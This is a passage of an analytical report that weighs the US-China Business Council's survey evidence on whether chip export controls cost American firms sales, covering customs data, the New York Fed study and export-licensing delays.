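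In *Member Survey 2026*, the Council again used customs data, this time to argue that export controls were "forcing buyers to go elsewhere" (Kyle Sullivan, 2026). The report said that China's direct imports of American chipmaking equipment fell by more than 34 percent in 2025, while imports from Singapore and Malaysia surged and Japanese and Dutch suppliers made gains.

The figures come from a Nikkei Asia analysis, republished by KrASIA as *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift*, which explains the surge differently. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, attributed it mainly to American toolmakers expanding their factories in the region. Lam is building up production in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA manufacture in Singapore. Chinese customs officers record machines shipped from these plants as imports from Southeast Asia, even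 though American companies sold them.

The amounts fit this explanation. Direct imports from the United States fell by about $1 billion, to about $2 billion. Imports from Singapore rose by about $0.8 billion, to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia by at least $1.7 billion, to $3.4 billion. The three American companies earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, more than nine times the value of the direct imports. Customs data do not identify the manufacturer, so they cannot be used to calculate exactly how much of the increase came from American companies. But the 34 percent fall in direct imports is poor evidence of lost sales. Gains by Japanese and Dutch suppliers would be better evidence of backfill, but the Council gave no figures for them.

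The shift to Southeast Asia takes factory work away from the United States even when an American company keeps the customer. CSIS found that the three toolmakers' equipment sales in China were worth 1.6 times all US exports of such equipment to China in 2021, and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that firms had first moved production abroad largely to legally avoid controls that applied only to exports from American soil. More recently, some Chinese customers have demanded that suppliers ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

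### The 2026 recommendation and the state of allied rules

In its 2026 survey report, the Council recommended adjusting US controls to "the availability of comparable technologies from non-US suppliers". It wanted the controls to be concentrated where the United States and its allies have a clear lead, and more flexible where foreign products are already available. This leans towards loosening the controls, though the Council also called for coordination with partners.

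The Council's recommendation is harder to apply when the only foreign supplier is an ally, because it doesn't specify whether a product sold only by allies counts as available. If a Japanese company makes a comparable machine, a non-US supplier exists, which is a reason to loosen the control. But if no Chinese company can make one, the United States and Japan together still have a clear lead, which is a reason to adopt a joint control. BIS took the second view in October 2023, when it restricted certain etching machines that were available only from members of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

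Allied rules still only partly match. The three countries run separate systems, as TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* describes, and allies have not copied the American practice of controlling goods made in other countries. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, allied companies may therefore be able to keep trading with China through overseas subsidiaries.

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which calls on allies to align their rules with Washington's and tighten them. It would cover parts and some older machines, and it singles out leading Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC and YMTC. Neither of its two versions had passed a floor vote when TrendForce described them, and it was unclear how Japan and the Netherlands would respond. Their cooperation matters most in lithography, because only the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Canon and Nikon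 make commercially viable machines.

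## Do the Council's surveys show that the controls cost American firms sales?

The Council's surveys are good evidence that some of its members have lost sales in China because of export controls. They do not show how much money those members lost, or how much of the loss came from the October 2022 rule. Some of the Council's most striking percentages leave out members that the controls did not affect. In 2026, 61 percent of affected respondents had lost sales to Chinese competitors, or about 28 percent of everyone who answered the question on export controls.

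### From lost sales to weaker security

The US-China Business Council argues that sales to China pay for American research. If firms lose those sales, it says, they do less research, which narrows the American lead that the controls were meant to protect. In its early 2025 filing, the Council told BIS that the controls had already led members to lay off American workers and cut back research. It gave no figures for the layoffs or the research cuts.

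Chip companies have particular reason to worry about losing customers because they pay huge sums up front and need large sales to spread the cost. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* warns that lost revenue would undermine these economies of scale. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, modelled the effects on research and jobs. Its results describe a worst case because it assumed that the controls would lead to a complete break with the Chinese market, which hasn't happened.

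In 2026 the US-China Business Council asked members how their China operations had benefited their American ones. Of 127 respondents, 32 percent said their China operations had helped fund research in the United States. More said those operations had helped fund global expansion (53 percent) or dividends (45 percent). Chip companies probably put more of their China earnings into research than banks or consumer brands do, but the Council published no separate figure for them.

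### A figure older than the rule

In its January 2023 filing, the US-China Business Council cited a finding that 45 percent of companies had lost sales. The figure comes from the Council's June 2022 survey of 117 members, which predates the rule and asked about US-China tensions in general. The 45 percent had lost sales because Chinese customers were unsure that an American supplier could keep delivering. This supports the Council's view that uncertainty alone drives customers away, but it can't show how the rule affected sales.

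The share was about half in the Council's 2023 survey, 45 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025. Among 117 companies, a rise of five or six points is only six or seven companies. Even if the 117 had been a random sample of the membership, the margin of error would have been about seven points either way.

The series therefore shows no clear jump after October 2022, but the rule could still have reduced sales. The Council counted companies, so a company that lost one order counts the same as one that lost a hundred, and a company that was already losing sales in June 2022 could lose many more without changing the percentage.

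In 2026 the figure reached 56 percent, but the Council had changed the wording to "lost sales due to policy restrictions or uncertainty", so a company could now also count sales that a government had forbidden outright. It is impossible to tell how much of the six-point rise came from the new wording. Only 123 respondents answered this part, so the 56 percent represents about 69 of them, or 40 percent of the 171 who had said whether tensions affected them.

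### What members said about export controls

Since 2024 the US-China Business Council has asked members directly whether and how US export controls and sanctions have affected them. It surveyed about 140 companies in 2024 and 130 in 2025. The 2026 survey had 175 respondents, of whom 159 answered this question.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected by US export controls and sanctions | 44% | around 40% | 46% |
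| Lost sales to Chinese competitors, share of those affected | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| Lost sales to international competitors, share of those affected | 30% | 49% | 47% |
| Lost sales to Chinese competitors, estimated share of all | 21% | 23% | 28% |
| Lost sales to international competitors, estimated share of all | 13% | 20% | 21% |

The Council published the number of answers only in 2026, when 72 affected respondents described the effects. Sixty-one percent of those 72 is about 44, or 28 percent of the 159.

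The earlier percentages must also be shares of affected companies, because the 48 percent that lost sales to Chinese suppliers in 2024 is larger than the 44 percent of all companies that were affected. In 2025 the Council reported that nearly 60 percent of "companies affected by export controls" had lost market share, but described the lost-sales figures from the same chart as shares of "respondents". A reader could easily conclude that most members had lost sales to Chinese rivals because of export controls, when the true figure was closer to a quarter.

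A quarter is still a lot for controls that Washington describes as narrow. The share that lost sales to Chinese competitors also rose in both years, as one would expect if the Council is right, though with samples this small the rise could be partly chance. The share of affected companies that lost sales to international competitors jumped from 30 to 49 percent, which is harder to dismiss as chance. The Council linked the worse results in 2025 to limits BIS announced in late 2024 on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which is used with AI chips.

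These figures don't isolate the effect of the October 2022 rule, because the survey question covers every US export control and sanction. In 2026, technology companies made up about 17 percent of respondents, but 46 percent of all respondents were affected. The Council is probably right that controls now reach well beyond the chip industry, but that also means many of the lost sales may have been unrelated to chips.

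Members also cited other problems more often than US regulation. When the Council asked in 2026 what held back their profits in China, 65 percent named Chinese competitors, 34 percent tariffs and 19 percent US government policy or regulation. The controls may have strengthened some of those competitors. Even so, 92 percent of respondents were profitable in China, up from 80 percent in 2024.

Affected companies also increasingly report conflicts between US and Chinese law, a problem that lost sales don't measure. The share reporting them rose from 34 percent in 2024 to 41 percent in 2025 and 59 percent in 2026. In April 2026, after the latest survey closed, China issued regulations that could lead to investigations of multinationals that comply with foreign export controls, such as those BIS enforces.

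The Council has offered one measure of blocked trade in dollars. According to its 2024 report, BIS approved licences for China worth $335 billion between 2018 and 2023 and rejected applications worth $545 billion, or about $91 billion a year. That is implausibly large as an estimate of lost sales, since the Council's figures for the fall in exports in 2025 imply that all US goods exports to China came to only about $142 billion in 2024. Some applications would have covered goods shipped from other countries, and exporters may ask for permission to ship more than their customers end up buying. But the Council pointed out that the total omits business that companies gave up without applying for a licence.

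### The New York Fed's $130 billion

In its early 2025 filing, the Council also cited the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for a $130 billion loss in the market value of American suppliers, which the Council attributed to "export controls on semiconductors". *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), the source of the figure, examines what happened to American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on the Entity List or on one of two similar lists, for military end users and for buyers that BIS could not verify. The study does not cover the October 2022 limits on chips and factories, and its suppliers include makers of industrial machinery as well as electronics.

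The researchers examined 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers. They compared each supplier's share price with what a standard stock market model predicted, from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after it. On average the shares fell 2.5 percent further than predicted, a loss of $857 million in market value per supplier, or roughly $130 billion across all 156. That total covers more than a decade of listings and reflects what investors expected at the time.

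The loss may also have been temporary. In a separate paper on mutual funds, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that the affected suppliers' share prices later recovered. They suggested that selling pressure had eased or that investors now required higher returns, neither of which would mean that the suppliers had regained their lost customers.

The study's less quoted results are more useful to the Council. Crosignani and colleagues compared affected suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industries that also exported to China. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent. Over the next three years, they did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries. This is much stronger evidence than a survey because the study had a comparison group and did not rely on companies to explain their own losses.

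The researchers also found that suppliers pulled back from Chinese customers that were not on any list. These suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more of these relationships than similar firms did, and formed at least 60 percent fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. The researchers thought suppliers might fear further controls, or fear that an unlisted customer would pass goods on to a listed one. The Council had complained of the same kind of overcaution in January 2023, but gave no figures.

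The study gives less support to the claim about research. Capital spending did not fall significantly, which the researchers took as a sign that the firms' long-term investment opportunities had not changed much. They did not report research spending separately, so they did not test the central step in the Council's argument.

### Whether the controls sped up Chinese substitution

In the same filing, the Council argued that the controls had "accelerated China's tech indigenization campaign", meaning its effort to replace foreign technology with Chinese products. American competition had made it hard for Chinese chip companies to win customers at home, and the controls removed some of that competition.

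As evidence, the Council cited its finding that 55 percent of respondents in 2024 had Chinese customers who were moving away from American companies. But it had asked them about the effects of Chinese industrial policy. The share has also barely changed since before the rule: it was 53 percent in 2022 and 2023, 55 percent in 2024, 58 percent in 2025 and 55 percent in 2026. If the controls had greatly accelerated the shift across the membership, more companies should have noticed it. The change could still have been large in the chip industry, which makes up a small part of the sample.

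The Council dated China's pursuit of self-sufficiency in chips to the 1960s. American suppliers would therefore have lost some Chinese customers even without the new controls, and the surveys cannot separate those losses from the ones the controls caused.

Crosignani and colleagues came closer to separating them by comparing Chinese companies on the US lists with other Chinese companies. After a listing, the listed companies dropped more American suppliers and took on more Chinese ones, while their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue, especially those in US-allied countries. Both Chinese substitution and foreign backfill therefore appear to have occurred.

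The number of suppliers doesn't measure the quality of what they sell, though. A chipmaker that replaces an advanced American machine with an inferior Chinese one has found a new supplier but has worse equipment. The results for individual listed companies also don't necessarily apply to controls on a whole country's chip industry.

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls imposed since 2022 have "clearly accelerated" China's drive for self-reliance. But Chinese toolmakers' research spending was already growing very fast before then, according to an earlier CSIS report. The Council is probably right that the controls added to the pressure for self-reliance, but its surveys don't show how much.

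### What sellers can't report

In a survey, sellers can report what the controls cost them, such as lost orders, but they don't know what a Chinese weapons laboratory failed to design because it couldn't get their products. Often the government intended to prevent the sales that companies report as losses.

If a Chinese buyer turns to a Chinese supplier, the control has kept the American product from that buyer. The Council overlooked this when it wrote in 2026 that its survey data confirmed that export controls were "failing at their stated objective" of denying China US technology. The control fails in its larger purpose if the replacement is nearly as good, but the annual survey report gives no figures on the quality of replacements.

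Washington also accepted some cost to American firms when it acted before its allies. Crosignani and colleagues cite one theoretical model in which export controls can be the best choice for a dominant country even though its own firms lose some value, and another in which comprehensive chip restrictions could raise welfare at home. They suggest that the government may need to stimulate domestic demand for the restricted products, and point to the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip research and manufacturing. If public money can replace lost Chinese revenue, lost sales need not reduce research, but such investments usually take years to produce results, while companies lose the revenue immediately.

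The revenue of American toolmakers does not yet show the damage that the Council fears. According to CSIS, the three largest increased their sales faster in China than elsewhere over the whole period from 2016 to 2024. They may still have lost many individual sales, and Chinese customers may have stockpiled tools that they would otherwise have bought later. But the companies had more Chinese revenue to spend on research.

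Outside analysts disagree about how much the United States gained from the controls. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* that the equipment controls have "significantly set back" China's production of AI chips and given the United States a strong advantage in AI infrastructure. In its report on localization, CSIS judges that the controls have disrupted access to leading-edge products but made only limited progress in constraining Chinese AI and high-end chips. Crosignani and colleagues note that the successes of Huawei and the AI company DeepSeek have also raised doubts about the controls' effectiveness. The losses in the Council's surveys may have been worth bearing if IAPS is right, but American firms bore them for a much smaller benefit if CSIS is.

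### Sales lost while waiting for a licence

Some lost sales are harder to justify on security grounds. Zheng, in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reported on a July 2026 Council survey of 31 respondents about delays in export licensing. Because of the delays, 73 percent had lost sales to Chinese competitors and 55 percent to international ones. For 82 percent, the pending licences covered items with comparable alternatives from non-American suppliers.

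These percentages probably come from only about 11 companies. Zheng did not print the number of answers, but all three percentages are multiples of one-eleventh, as are the other figures for losses. If 11 companies answered, the 73 percent would be eight companies. More than a third put their losses in the tens of millions of dollars or higher, so even a few companies could have lost a lot of money.

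CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports similar results from a separate survey. Three industry associations distributed it between January and March 2026, and it also drew 31 substantive responses, about two-thirds of them from the semiconductor industry. Fifty-four percent of respondents reported losing business or contracts because of licensing delays, and 56 percent reported average review times of over 180 days. BIS is supposed to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days.

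CSIS acknowledged that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, that the sample was small, and that the survey did not separate delays on licences for China from delays on licences for allies. The same companies may also have answered both surveys. But official figures also show that licensing has slowed. According to Zheng, BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. The 2025 average is far shorter than the times most companies in the CSIS survey reported, probably because chips get more scrutiny than other exports.

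When BIS takes a year to approve a licence, the company may lose the customer with no gain to security, whereas a refusal at least means BIS has decided that the sale would do harm. Delays and refusals can be hard to tell apart, though. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the final stage while BIS leaders decided on policy. Such a delay acts as an unannounced ban, except that the companies don't know whether to keep waiting or tell the customer to buy elsewhere.
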